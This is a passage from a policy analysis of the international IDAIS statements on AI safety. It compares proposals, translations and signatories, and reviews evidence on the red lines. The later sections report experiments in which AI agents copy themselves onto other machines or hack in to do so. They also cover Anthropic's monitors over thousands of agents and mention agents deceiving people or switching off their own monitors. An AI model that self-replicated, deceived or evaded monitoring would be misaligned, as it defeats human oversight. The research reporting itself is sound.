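| Coordination process for advanced AI | Ditchley | "international coordination process" | Joint rule or body |
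| Ability to shut down systems and their copies | Ditchley | "Governments should cooperate" | Joint rule or body |
| Red lines | Beijing | "international coordination mechanism" | Joint rule or body |
| Audit of national rules, tied to market access | Beijing | "international audit" | Joint rule or body |
| Institutions to govern the most advanced AI | Beijing | "multilateral institutions" | Joint rule or body |
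| Contingency plan | Venice | "coordinate to develop" | Joint rule or body |
| Body for national safety authorities | Venice | "an international body" | Joint rule or body |
| Long-term regime against catastrophic models | Venice | "international governance regime" | Joint rule or body |
| Mutual recognition of safety frameworks | Venice | "states should collaborate" | Joint rule or body |
| Safety and verification funds | Venice | "a wide range of governments" | Joint rule or body |
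| Verifiable red lines | Shanghai | "the international community" | Joint rule or body |
| Body for standards and verification | Shanghai | "international body" | Joint rule or body |
| Sharing signs of cyberattacks | London | "Cross-jurisdictional arrangements" | Joint rule or body |
| Screening of DNA orders | London | "Coordinate internationally" | Joint rule or body |
| Registration, data-centre monitoring and audits | Ditchley | "In domestic regulation" | Parallel duty |
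| One third of public AI research money for safety | Ditchley, Beijing | "government agencies", "government funders" | Parallel duty |
| Registration of models and training runs | Beijing | "domestic registration" | Parallel duty |
| Requirements against crossing red lines | Beijing | "Domestic regulators" | Parallel duty |
| Authorities to deal with AI incidents | Venice | "within their jurisdictions" | Parallel duty |
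| Compulsory testing and audits | Venice | "States should mandate" | Parallel duty |
| Evaluation of models for cyber and biological misuse | London | "domestic capacity" | Parallel duty |
| Thresholds that can delay a release | London | "Governments and developers" | Parallel duty |
| Protection of critical infrastructure | London | "national cybersecurity agencies" | Parallel duty |
| One third of company AI research money for safety | Ditchley, Beijing | "AI developers" | Developer duty |
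| Proof that a system will not cross red lines | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice | "developers" | Developer duty |
| Safety case | Venice | "Developers should submit" | Developer duty |
| Safety assurance | Shanghai | "from developers" | Developer duty |
| Access controls and other model safeguards | London | "developers should adopt" | Developer duty |

Seventeen of the 31 rows are joint work, but only three of those are research. The totals depend heavily on how the table divides proposals into rows. Listing the refusal training, identity checks, data filtering and misuse monitoring from London separately would raise the number of developer duties from five to eight. The count also doesn't measure importance. Compulsory screening of DNA orders, which might prevent a pandemic, counts as one row, and so does a series of workshops.

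The classes also do not show how strongly the signatories wanted each proposal. The Venice signatories wrote that developers "must" demonstrate safety to the authorities, but that the international community "should consider" setting up the joint processes. Some proposals were too small or too tentative to include. For instance, the Venice signatories suggested that states could give AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public interest, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. That would be a parallel duty of states, although individual engineers would have to change their behaviour.

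A more basic limit of relying on the statements' wording is that the signatories may not act on what they agreed to say. A professor who signed a call for international collaborations may never take part in one, perhaps because a university or government forbids it, while other researchers collaborate across borders without having signed anything. Readers also cannot tell from a word like "domestic" why the signatories chose it. They may have thought that national registers would work better than an international one, or they may have settled for the most that everyone could accept.

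### Research that scientists would do together

Verification research is the clearest case of joint research in the five texts. The Venice signatories specified the work, the funding sources, and the reason for working in international teams, which was that the results had to earn global trust. No other research proposal includes all three.

The signatories also wrote that the research should be "conducted globally", but that phrase alone would not make it joint work, since national teams working in secret from one another would also fit it. Their stated reason for global research was independence, which is a different aim from trust between states. An American team with no ties to any AI company could be independent and still fail to convince officials in Beijing.

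Trust is a much stronger reason for joint work on verification than on other safety research. A training method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests works equally well whoever invented it. A program that checks whether a Chinese developer ran its safety tests is useful only if both the Chinese and the Americans trust the result. The developer might fear that a program written by Americans was copying its secrets, and the Americans might suspect that one written by the developer's colleagues always reported a pass. A team from both countries that had spent a month attacking the program could reassure both governments, because each would hear the findings from its own people.

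This is a better argument for testing verification tools together than for building them together. One country could write a tool, publish the code and invite foreign experts to attack it. Joint development would still help, because experts who saw the early designs would know where to look for weaknesses, but it isn't necessary.

The other two proposals for joint research are looser. The "global network" of institutions that the Ditchley signatories wanted might run shared projects, or its members might only exchange reports. The proposal is joint because one country cannot form a global network, but it does not require any two researchers to work on the same problem. The safety institutes that met in San Francisco in 2024 have a network of this general kind, which does not include China.

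The Beijing proposal is more practical. A visiting researcher spends months in another laboratory, where people discuss failed experiments and unfinished ideas that never get published. Much of this would not need government money or permission, although visitors would usually need visas. Several signatories ran institutes and could have invited one another's students the following term. Joint research is therefore the class of proposals the signatories had the most control over, and it is also the smallest class.

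Tsinghua University reports that Fynn Heide led a delegation from the Safe AI Forum to Andrew Yao's College of Artificial Intelligence in March 2026, where they held a joint seminar on AI safety. The university does not mention any shared project resulting from the seminar.

Neither the published accounts of the Shanghai statement nor the London text contains a proposal for joint research. Concordia AI describes the Shanghai request as investment in safe-by-design research, but does not name the investors or suggest that they would work together. It does, however, report two proposals for cooperation at the World AI Conference, which opened the day after the Shanghai meeting ended. Harry Shum, a former head of AI and research at Microsoft, called for China and the United States to cooperate on basic research, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, proposed personnel exchanges.

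At the same conference, Geoffrey Hinton suggested instead that each country conduct its own "sovereign" research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Under the sorting rule this is a parallel duty, because a country can do the research and publish it without a partner. Hinton had just signed the Shanghai statement, so a signatory could support close international coordination of standards and still prefer separate research.

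Hinton's suggestion of separate research fits the idea of AI safety as a global public good. Everyone can benefit from a published safety method, even if nobody else helped to find it, and the Ditchley signatories had asked for advances in safety to be "shared widely". A global public good therefore need not be produced jointly. Separate research also lets a country keep its laboratories closed to a rival, and if two teams reach the same result independently, both have more reason to believe it. But each country decides what to publish, and it may withhold a discovery that also makes models more powerful. Under Hinton's plan, each side would also have to persuade the other afterwards that its verification tools could be trusted.

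### Was the funding share ever joint?

The Ditchley and Beijing statements call for one third of AI research spending to go to safety, but this was never joint work. Companies would spend a third of their own budgets, which is a developer duty, and public funders would spend a third of theirs, which is a parallel duty.

The Beijing signatories put the demand to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety under the heading "Technical Collaboration", directly after the proposal for visiting researchers. They said that the growing field would need more money, so they may have hoped that some of it would pay for the visits. But they did not reserve any of the money for exchanges, so a government could meet the demand without funding them. For example, two countries with public AI research budgets of $3 billion and $1.5 billion could spend $1 billion and $500 million on safety, all at their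 own universities, without any of the researchers meeting a foreign colleague.

The Venice statement shows that a funding share can be joint. Its signatories wanted a "significant fraction" of global AI research spending to go into shared safety and verification funds. If the two imaginary countries were the only ones with AI research, and 5 per cent of their combined $4.5 billion went into the funds, the funds would receive $225 million. The countries would spend $1.5 billion under the one-third rule, but researchers from both could apply for all of the $225 million. The Venice statement made the funding share joint but, unlike the one-third rule, did not give a number.

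The funds count as a joint body instead of joint research because the states would together create a source of money. Classing them with the research they pay for would give four research rows instead of three, all from the first three meetings. In London the signatories returned to a parallel duty, asking governments to fund research on safeguards without specifying a share or proposing a common fund.

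### What states would set up together

All five statements propose joint rules or bodies, but the reasons for acting together vary. In the Ditchley statement, governments would cooperate on shutdown because copies of a dangerous system may be running in several countries. The red lines in the Beijing and Shanghai statements are joint because a developer that respects them falls behind competitors that do not.

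The Beijing signatories made the broadest proposals. They wanted multilateral institutions and agreements that could enforce the red lines and share the benefits of AI widely, and they also asked for measures against the spread of the most dangerous technologies. Sharing the benefits may conflict with limiting the spread, since a model that helps a poor country's hospitals design medicines may also help someone design a poison. The signatories did not say who would decide these cases, although any such institution would face them often.

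The joint proposals in the Venice statement depend on parallel ones, which each state carries out on its own. Each state first creates an authority to deal with AI incidents, and these authorities then coordinate to write the contingency plan. A state without an authority cannot take part in the planning. A state that cares about the joint plan should therefore start with its parallel duties, and progress on those is a fair early sign of whether the joint work will happen.

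The two joint proposals from London are narrower. One is to share signs of attack, such as the address of a server that criminals use or a piece of their code. If someone used an American company's model to attack a hospital in Chengdu, the company could see the attacker's instructions and the hospital could see the damage, but neither could see the whole attack. Exchanging this information requires an arrangement between the two countries. The idea also had a precedent in China. Concordia AI noted that the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the 2025 World AI Conference, included a global framework for sharing information on threats.

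DNA screening is close to the border between joint and domestic work. Each state would screen orders under its own law, and the signatories wanted to build on existing national rules, so part of the work is clearly domestic. But they asked governments to "coordinate", which takes more than one government, whereas the Beijing signatories had asked regulators to "adopt" requirements.

London is also the only one of the Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London texts to name countries. Its signatories wrote that the leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility for coordination. Earlier signatories referred to states, governments or leading AI nations in general. Naming the two countries makes the request more direct, though the London text proposes fewer joint institutions than the Venice text.

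### Why London leaves evaluation to each state

The London signatories left the evaluation of models to each state. They wanted the leading AI jurisdictions to develop "domestic capacity" to test models for risks of cyberattacks and biological misuse. They did not ask for common tests or for states to accept one another's results, although the Venice signatories had wanted mutual recognition and China's 2025 action plan had called for shared testing platforms.

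They gave no reason, but it may be that sharing these tests could help a rival carry out an attack. To test whether a model can carry out a state-level cyberattack, evaluators need to know how states carry out cyberattacks. Their practice network may contain weaknesses that nobody else has discovered, and a rival who received the test could use them. A biological test has the same problem if it includes the steps that a model should not be able to explain. The signatories recognised this danger when they asked for research on biological defence that would avoid "advancing offensive capabilities as a byproduct". A test for deception is easier to share because a rival would learn little from it that could help in an attack.

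Separate evaluation has drawbacks, however. Only the leading jurisdictions would build the capacity to test models, so a country such as Kenya would have to rely on foreign evaluations. The signatories wanted states to share signs of attacks, but did not ask them to share their evaluation results. Even a leading jurisdiction might have trouble testing foreign models. American evaluators can download an open Chinese model and test it freely, but Chinese evaluators would need the developer's permission to test an American model that runs only on its developer's servers. They probably would not get it for a model with advanced cyber abilities.

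Differences between evaluators would matter most for open models. If either American or Chinese officials approve an open model while the other country's officials delay one with the same abilities, attackers everywhere can download the approved model. The stricter decision then protects nobody for long, so the most lenient of the leading jurisdictions would in effect set the standard for open models worldwide.

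## What translations, signatories and participants reveal about each side

Everyone who signs a joint statement signs the same text, so the text cannot show what either side wanted. For example, a Chinese policy adviser and an American company researcher might both accept a call for each country to run its own tests of AI models, the adviser because it would keep foreigners out of Chinese laboratories and the researcher because his government could start at once.

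Some evidence lies outside the English texts, in the statements' Chinese versions, the signatory lists that IDAIS publishes, and remarks that several participants have made in their own names.

### The Chinese and English versions

The Chinese versions are probably translations. Ya-Qin Zhang's institute at Tsinghua labels its Chinese copies of the Venice and London texts "official Chinese translation". The Ditchley press release prints a "Chinese statement" after the English one but does not indicate which was written first. Nobody has named the translators, so a difference between the English and Chinese versions may reflect a political preference, a habit of official Chinese prose, or haste.

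Haste certainly caused some of the differences between the English and Chinese texts. In English, the London signatories warned that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" were at stake, but Tsinghua University's Chinese copy gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. No government has a reason to lower the first figure and raise the second. Small differences in tone also mean little, because the opening of the Ditchley text has two Chinese versions. The risks are "intolerable" in the one that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published and "unacceptable" in the one on the IDAIS website.

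The table lists the differences that could affect how a reader understands a proposal.

| Statement | English | Chinese | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | "global public good" | 全球的共同利益 | the world's common interest |
| Ditchley | "to regulators' satisfaction" | 以获得监管机构的批准 | in order to obtain regulators' approval |
| Ditchley | "may pose an existential risk" | 将……构成生存性风险 | will pose an existential risk |
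| Ditchley | one third "on AI safety" | 用于人工智能安全研究 | on AI safety research |
| Beijing | "coordination" | 合作 | cooperation |
| Venice | "global public good" | 全球公共产品 | global public good |
| Venice | "authorities" | 部门 | departments |
| Venice | "tripwires" | 预警触发点, 预警机制 | early-warning trigger points, early-warning mechanism |
| Venice | "safety case" | 安全案例, 安全报告 | safety example, safety report |
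| London | "commit to prevention efforts" | 承诺共同努力防范 | commit to joint efforts to prevent |
| London | "domestic capacity" | 自主评测能力 | independent capacity for evaluation |
| London | "minimal capacity" | 资源极为有限 | extremely limited resources |

The English and Chinese versions of the Ditchley sentence on regulators would have different effects if a regulator had not replied to a developer's evidence by the planned release date. Under the English version, the developer could argue that its evidence was good enough and that nobody had objected. Under the Chinese version, it would have to wait for approval. The translators also changed "should demonstrate" to "must prove". They may simply have used the form of regulation they knew from China's existing rules on algorithms.

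The Chinese version also narrows the demand for a third of R&D spending by requiring that the money go to safety *research*. The imaginary company with a $1 billion budget could count its $40 million of long-term research but probably not its filters, so its share would be about 4 per cent.

The change from "public good" to "common interest" matters less than the difference in meaning suggests. Economists use "public good" for something that markets tend to undersupply, which is an argument for public money, while a common interest is only something that everyone shares. But the Ditchley signatories asked for public and private investment in both languages, and by Venice the translators used the standard economic term. Chinese officials also accept the term. The action plan from the 2025 World AI Conference, reproduced in Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), states that AI itself can be an "international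 public good" that benefits humanity. The signatories had applied the phrase to safety, whereas a government that applies it to AI is more likely to be thinking of access to the technology.

The Chinese text of the Venice statement resolves one ambiguity and creates two others. Its word for "authorities" means agencies, not legal powers. "Safety case" has no settled Chinese equivalent. The text uses 案例, which usually means an example or a case study, so a reader might think that developers only had to supply examples of safe behaviour. Elsewhere it uses "safety report", which could describe a much looser document than a structured argument. The closest translation is "highly credible argument", in the summary. The text also uses 预警 ("early warning") for both tripwires and early-warning thresholds. In the passage on minimum measures, the tripwire becomes an early-warning "mechanism", which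 might be an alarm that nobody has to act on.

The Beijing and Shanghai texts reveal less. In the Beijing lines that IDAIS displays in both languages, Cold War "coordination" in English becomes "cooperation" in Chinese, which is warmer but hardly changes the policy. For Shanghai, the English line on display is a warning that some systems already undermine their creators' control, while the Chinese line beside it is about "ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems" for the sake of human well-being. The difference does not show a disagreement, because the lines are not translations of each other.

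### Joint prevention and independent testing in London

The London translation differs from the English in a more consistent way. The English twice recommends that countries "commit to prevention efforts", and both times the Chinese has them commit to working together. The university's Chinese introduction, like its English news report, describes the prevention as coordinated. Under the Chinese wording, this recommendation would count as joint work. The translators may have had a political reason, but 共同努力 ("joint efforts") is also a stock phrase that a Chinese writer might add without thinking. Or they may have worked from an earlier draft in which the English was stronger.

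On testing models, the Chinese wording points the other way. The London text calls on leading jurisdictions to build "domestic capacity" in its paragraphs on cyberattacks and biology, and the Chinese translation renders "domestic" as 自主 (acting by oneself or under one's own direction). The translators used the same word for "autonomous" AI systems. In Chinese technology policy, it often appears with 可控 ("controllable") in a slogan about not depending on foreign suppliers. The Venice translation used a plainer term, 本国 ("own country"), for the regulators developers answer to. A Chinese official could therefore read the London text as support for building test tools without foreign help, while the English only specifies where the capacity should be.

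自主 can also just mean "its own", so this reading is possible but not certain. If it is right, the Chinese version calls for more cooperation against attackers and more independence in judging models. That would suit a government that wants foreign help catching criminals but does not want foreigners deciding whether a Chinese model is safe.

The English and Chinese footnotes also define non-state actors differently. The English one covers individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm hired by a government is non-governmental but authorised, so it fits only the English definition. A soldier who uses military tools to steal money for himself fits the Chinese definition better. Earlier reports had found state-sponsored groups using AI in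 attacks, so the hired firm is a realistic case, and two governments that adopted the text could disagree about whether it covered the firm.

The versions also differ on the London forecast about attackers with "minimal capacity". The Chinese statement describes capacity in terms of resources, while the university's English report uses "minimal technical capacity". A rich attacker with minimal technical skill would fit the second description but not the first.

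### Who signed

IDAIS's lists of signatories for the first four meetings contain 58 different people. The table counts them by their main posts.

| Meeting | Signatories | Based in mainland China | Chinese AI companies with staff on the list | Western AI developers with staff on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | 19 | 4 | None | None |
| Beijing | 24 | 13 | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, RealAI | None |
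| Venice | 31 | 11 | Zhipu AI | Anthropic |
| Shanghai | 32 | 15 | StepFun, RealAI | Anthropic |

Most signatories are academics. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who also teaches at New York University and signed at Venice and Shanghai, is the only one employed by a leading Western developer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States and was an adviser to xAI, signed at Shanghai. No employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta signed any of the four texts. The demands on developers therefore come mostly from people who would not have to meet them. Among the signatories who work for developers, more came from Chinese companies than from Western ones.

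People close to government are also more common on the Chinese side. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed at Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, as did Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, signed at Shanghai. The other side included officials from Singapore and the OECD, and former officials such as Mary Robinson, but nobody with a post in the American government. Fu, Xue and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took part in the Venice meeting remotely, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院).

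Only six people appear on all four lists: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave. Absences are hard to interpret. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had three signatories at the meeting it co-hosted, two at Venice and none at Shanghai, which two local institutes hosted. The change of host probably explains this better than any change in the academy's views. Zeng signed the first three statements but not the fourth, although he kept warning about the same dangers. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted. Two of its scientists signed the statement but he did not, perhaps because he thought his signature would be taken as the laboratory's.

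Sources disagree about whether Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four founders, signed at Venice. IDAIS's list omits him. Futurism counts him among the signatories, but the same sentence calls Geoffrey Hinton a "Turing Institute" scientist, apparently confusing the institute with the Turing Award. IDAIS's lists have errors too. The entry for Karine Perset of the OECD includes an MIT professorship that looks like a leftover from another signatory's entry. Zhang convened the Venice meeting, attended it and praised the series in the organisers' announcement, and he signed the other four statements. He most likely signed this one too and was left off the list by mistake, though the Futurism report is not strong evidence because it may have assumed his signature.

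### What participants said in their own names

The Ditchley press release quotes all four founders. Zhang said it was crucial for governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research and engineering, and Yao wanted people to "work together as a global community", while Bengio and Russell spoke about what developers must prove before they may build a system. Four short quotations selected by a press officer are weak evidence, but they fit the common impression that Chinese participants preferred cooperation and funding to prohibitions.

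Later remarks weaken that impression. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Yao as warning in 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that there was a risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind". MIRI is an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and it was collecting encouraging examples, so its selection is not a survey of Chinese opinion. Still, at least two of the Chinese signatories were willing to state the most alarming part of the case in public.

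Zeng's talk slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, also show a tension within one signatory's views. He describes neural networks that evolve better designs by themselves as progress, then asks what happens if a self-evolving AI changes its goals or learns to cheat people without their noticing. He links to the IDAIS statement nearby. The Beijing red line on self-improvement would forbid such systems only if they improve without explicit human approval and help. A scientist who works on evolving networks could accept that line more easily than a complete ban.

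### Did governments use the statements?

After the Venice meeting in September 2024, Zhang called the statements "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's. This was the strongest claim about their influence, but he gave no example in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, and as a founder of the series he had an interest in making it.

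The best candidate is China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards body issued in the same month. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it dealt substantially with the risks of frontier AI. A second candidate is a set of safety commitments for Chinese companies, which CAICT led several institutes in presenting on 26 July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese information security website, reports that this version added frontier AI risks and international cooperation to commitments published the previous December. The Shanghai dialogue had ended the day before the presentation, and two CAICT staff members had signed its statement.

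The dates suggest a possible link, but the Shanghai statement cannot have caused the new commitments, because the institutes must have written them before it was finished. The earlier statements might have influenced them, but it is equally possible that the CAICT staff brought their institute's ideas to the dialogue. Chinese officials could also have learned about frontier risks from the government summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, or from their own scientists, whose concerns the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces back to the late 2010s. None of the accounts of the two Chinese documents credits IDAIS.

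Access is easier to establish. On 24 July 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue, the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other experts. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) gives the World AI Conference as the occasion and reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development. The meeting is not evidence that Chen adopted Hinton's proposals.

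The strongest evidence that the dialogues have had little influence is the relationship between the two governments. The same newsletter reported in 2024 that both had indicated a second round of official AI talks was likely. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), no round had followed the first, held in May 2024, by the time Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying has headed, so she is hardly hostile to the dialogues. Three of the five IDAIS statements appeared during those two years. Zhang's claim is plausible if "references" means that officials read the statements, but there is no public evidence that any government changed a rule because of them.

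### Did the signatories already agree?

The obvious objection to treating the statements as a consensus between China and the West is that the organisers invited people who already agreed. Before Ditchley, for example, Zeng had signed both an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, as MIRI notes. Max Tegmark, who signed at Ditchley and Shanghai, heads the institute that published the pause letter, and Hendrycks heads the centre behind the extinction statement. Even if only one Chinese AI researcher in a hundred shared these worries, the organisers could easily have found the 15 China-based signatories of the Shanghai text.

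Selection happens a second time when participants decide whether to sign. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, reported that more than 20 scientists and governance experts attended the Ditchley meeting from 18 to 20 October 2023. Nineteen people signed, so at least two attendees probably did not, and nobody has published their reasons. The lists also include people who would be unlikely to refuse. Six of the 31 people listed at Venice are from the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute, which organised or hosted the meeting.

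The Beijing statement opens by comparing AI with the nuclear danger of the Cold War. 苏 and 贾 (2025), two Chinese international relations scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who are outside the group, call this kind of comparison a trap in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*. They argue that it ignores how differently AI and nuclear technology work and affect the world, and that a Cold War frame reduces a complicated international situation to two powers and overlooks everyone else. They want global cooperation on AI safety, but with a model of governance designed for AI.

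Their second point applies to the lists as well as the analogy. None of the 58 signatories lists a post in India, Africa or Latin America. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that dialogue between scientists can make AI safety less political and the global conversation more inclusive. So far, the range of IDAIS signatories doesn't support the claim about inclusiveness.

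The best reply to the objection is that several of these people have official standing, whatever their reasons for attending. Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. If the authorities let people with these views represent China abroad, the views are at least acceptable in Beijing. Their opinions are therefore better evidence than those of 15 unknown professors would be.

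The association's official standing is evidence of tolerance, not agreement. Carnegie calls the people behind the association "policy entrepreneurs", a term for those who promote an idea inside a political system, and such advocates may go well beyond what the officials they advise accept. Carnegie is not a neutral observer, since its president signed the Venice statement. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name means "research network on AI development and safety". None of the signatories could speak for Washington's view, and the association's official standing does not make up for that.

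### What "human control" means in Chinese official speech

The statements and Chinese officials both call for human control of AI, but the officials often mean more by control than the ability to correct a system or shut it down. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) calls on states to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. It also opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's social system and social order. The 2025 action plan lists "safe and controllable" among its principles, along with respect for sovereignty.

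The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, which makes it easy to combine the two concerns. CAICT and its partners translated it as "Security and Safety" in the English version of their commitments. An IDAIS signatory who writes 人工智能安全 for "AI safety" uses the same term as an official worried about espionage or unrest.

A model can be under control in one sense and not in the other. Suppose a Chinese company's chatbot always obeys its engineers and never resists being shut down, but answers political questions in ways the censors forbid. An alignment researcher would consider it under human control, but an official would not. Suppose instead that a hospital in Wuhan relies on a well-behaved American model running on servers in Oregon. The researcher would again be satisfied, but the official would worry that the American company or its government could switch it off.

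None of this shows that Chinese officials use "human control" only as a phrase for censorship or self-reliance. Premier Li Qiang's remark that AI should always remain under human control fits the scientists' meaning well. In his speech to the 2026 World AI Conference (People's Daily, 2026), Xi Jinping asked how people should live with machines once they begin to think. But his three other questions concerned security, ethics and the gap between rich and poor countries, and his first recommendation was to promote openness and innovation.

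The difference would matter most if Chinese regulators put an IDAIS proposal into law. They could require proof that a model refuses forbidden political questions, runs on Chinese servers and has a Chinese company responsible for it, and sincerely describe these requirements as a guarantee of human control. A coding agent that sometimes switches off its own monitor could still meet all of them.

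## What experiments and incidents show about the red lines

Researchers have now tested AI systems for much of what the Beijing signatories wanted to rule out. Laboratory tests show what a system can do under conditions that researchers choose, and researchers can repeat them. Incidents show what systems did when nobody had planned it, but without repeated trials under different conditions, it is hard to tell what caused the behaviour or how often it would happen again.

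The public evidence supports these answers:

| Red line | Crossed as worded? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Yes, by some open models | Whether a prepared test environment counts as "assistance" |
| Improvement | No | How little a person can do and still be assisting |
| Weapons | Not shown | "substantially", "design" |
| Cyberattacks | Probably | "serious" |
| Power seeking | Arguably, in one incident | "unduly", and whether power must be the aim |
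| Deception | Not shown | "consistently" |

### Replication

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has run the most direct tests of whether a system can copy itself. One member, Xudong Pan, signed the Shanghai statement. The group's first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), describes an experiment in which a system running on open models from Alibaba and Meta set up a working copy of itself on a second machine.

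In a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models ten times each. They told each system to copy itself onto a machine it had permission to use, but did not tell it how. A trial succeeded only if the copy ran independently and answered a greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, two of them in seven of their ten trials. A model small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer succeeded three times. Some of the other 21 systems may also be able to copy themselves, since a system that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of failing all ten trials.

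The researchers mainly used open models because closed models run on their developers' servers. An agent built on a closed model could copy its own program, but the copy would stop working if the developer switched the model off.

This makes the highest success rates so far harder to interpret. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up a copy of a model there. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but they were copying Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. When Qwen models copied themselves, the larger one succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts and the smaller one in up to 33 per cent. Qwen therefore crossed the Beijing line. If Qwen is the weaker model, Opus did not cross it, although Opus's result is more worrying.

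The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, splits replication into smaller tasks, such as buying computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tasks, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. The institute considered success in real conditions unlikely at that time. It also says that a model that fails the individual tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them.

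The Fudan trials have the opposite weakness, because they cover the whole process but in an easy environment. Still, some open models have crossed the red line as worded. It covers the ability itself, so copying on instruction counts. One could argue that the researchers assisted by providing the machine and the login details. That argument is weaker for the experiments by Air and colleagues, where the agents had to get into the machine themselves, although the researchers had chosen easy targets.

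### Improvement

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its models. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026. That figure does not show who decided what the code should do.

In September 2026 the company published a more useful measure, which rates its AI research and development on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from work people do without AI to work AI does without people. Between these extremes, AI "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated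 or led in more than 90 per cent.

None of the work had reached the highest level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes that level as one where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. The ratings are Anthropic's own judgements, based on Slack messages and other internal records, and the company plans to bring in independent evaluators.

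The improvement line has therefore not been crossed at Anthropic, because people still approve and assist, but their part is shrinking. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action first and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reached a person. Staff who supervise individual tasks presumably see more, but nobody outside the company knows how closely they look.

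METR (2026) found a related problem in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its reviewers thought the staff survey behind the company's conclusion on automated research was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way the company framed the questions. They also wrote that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. The Beijing line has the same gap, since a company whose engineers barely assist still complies with it.

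### Help with weapons

In a UK AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The models therefore improved the odds, though by how much is uncertain.

An odds ratio of 4.7 means the odds of success were 4.7 times as high with AI, which is different from people being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, about 34 in 100 would succeed with AI. If 50 in 100 succeeded without AI, about 82 would succeed with it. Most people would call either increase substantial.

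A feasible protocol does not guarantee a result in the laboratory, because beginners also need manual skill and have to notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 novices in a physical laboratory, the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not choose a favourable method afterwards. They also used independent adjudicators. Both the trial and the London signatories' doubts about practical help for non-experts concerned the AI of mid-2025.

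These two studies relate to different parts of the red line. Writing a protocol is fairly close to the "design" of a weapon, while practical work matters more for production, which the biological weapons convention also bans. Because neither group was making a weapon and recovering a virus has legitimate uses, the evidence does not show that any system has crossed the line. It does show that AI substantially helps beginners write a protocol for a related task, and a strict regulator could reasonably stop a model on that basis, since the Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers.

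Neither study measured how much the models help trained biologists. UK AISI found that the best models were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at giving advice on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Such advice might matter more to a small group with a laboratory and some training than to a complete beginner, but the comparison did not measure what people achieved with it.

### Cyberattacks

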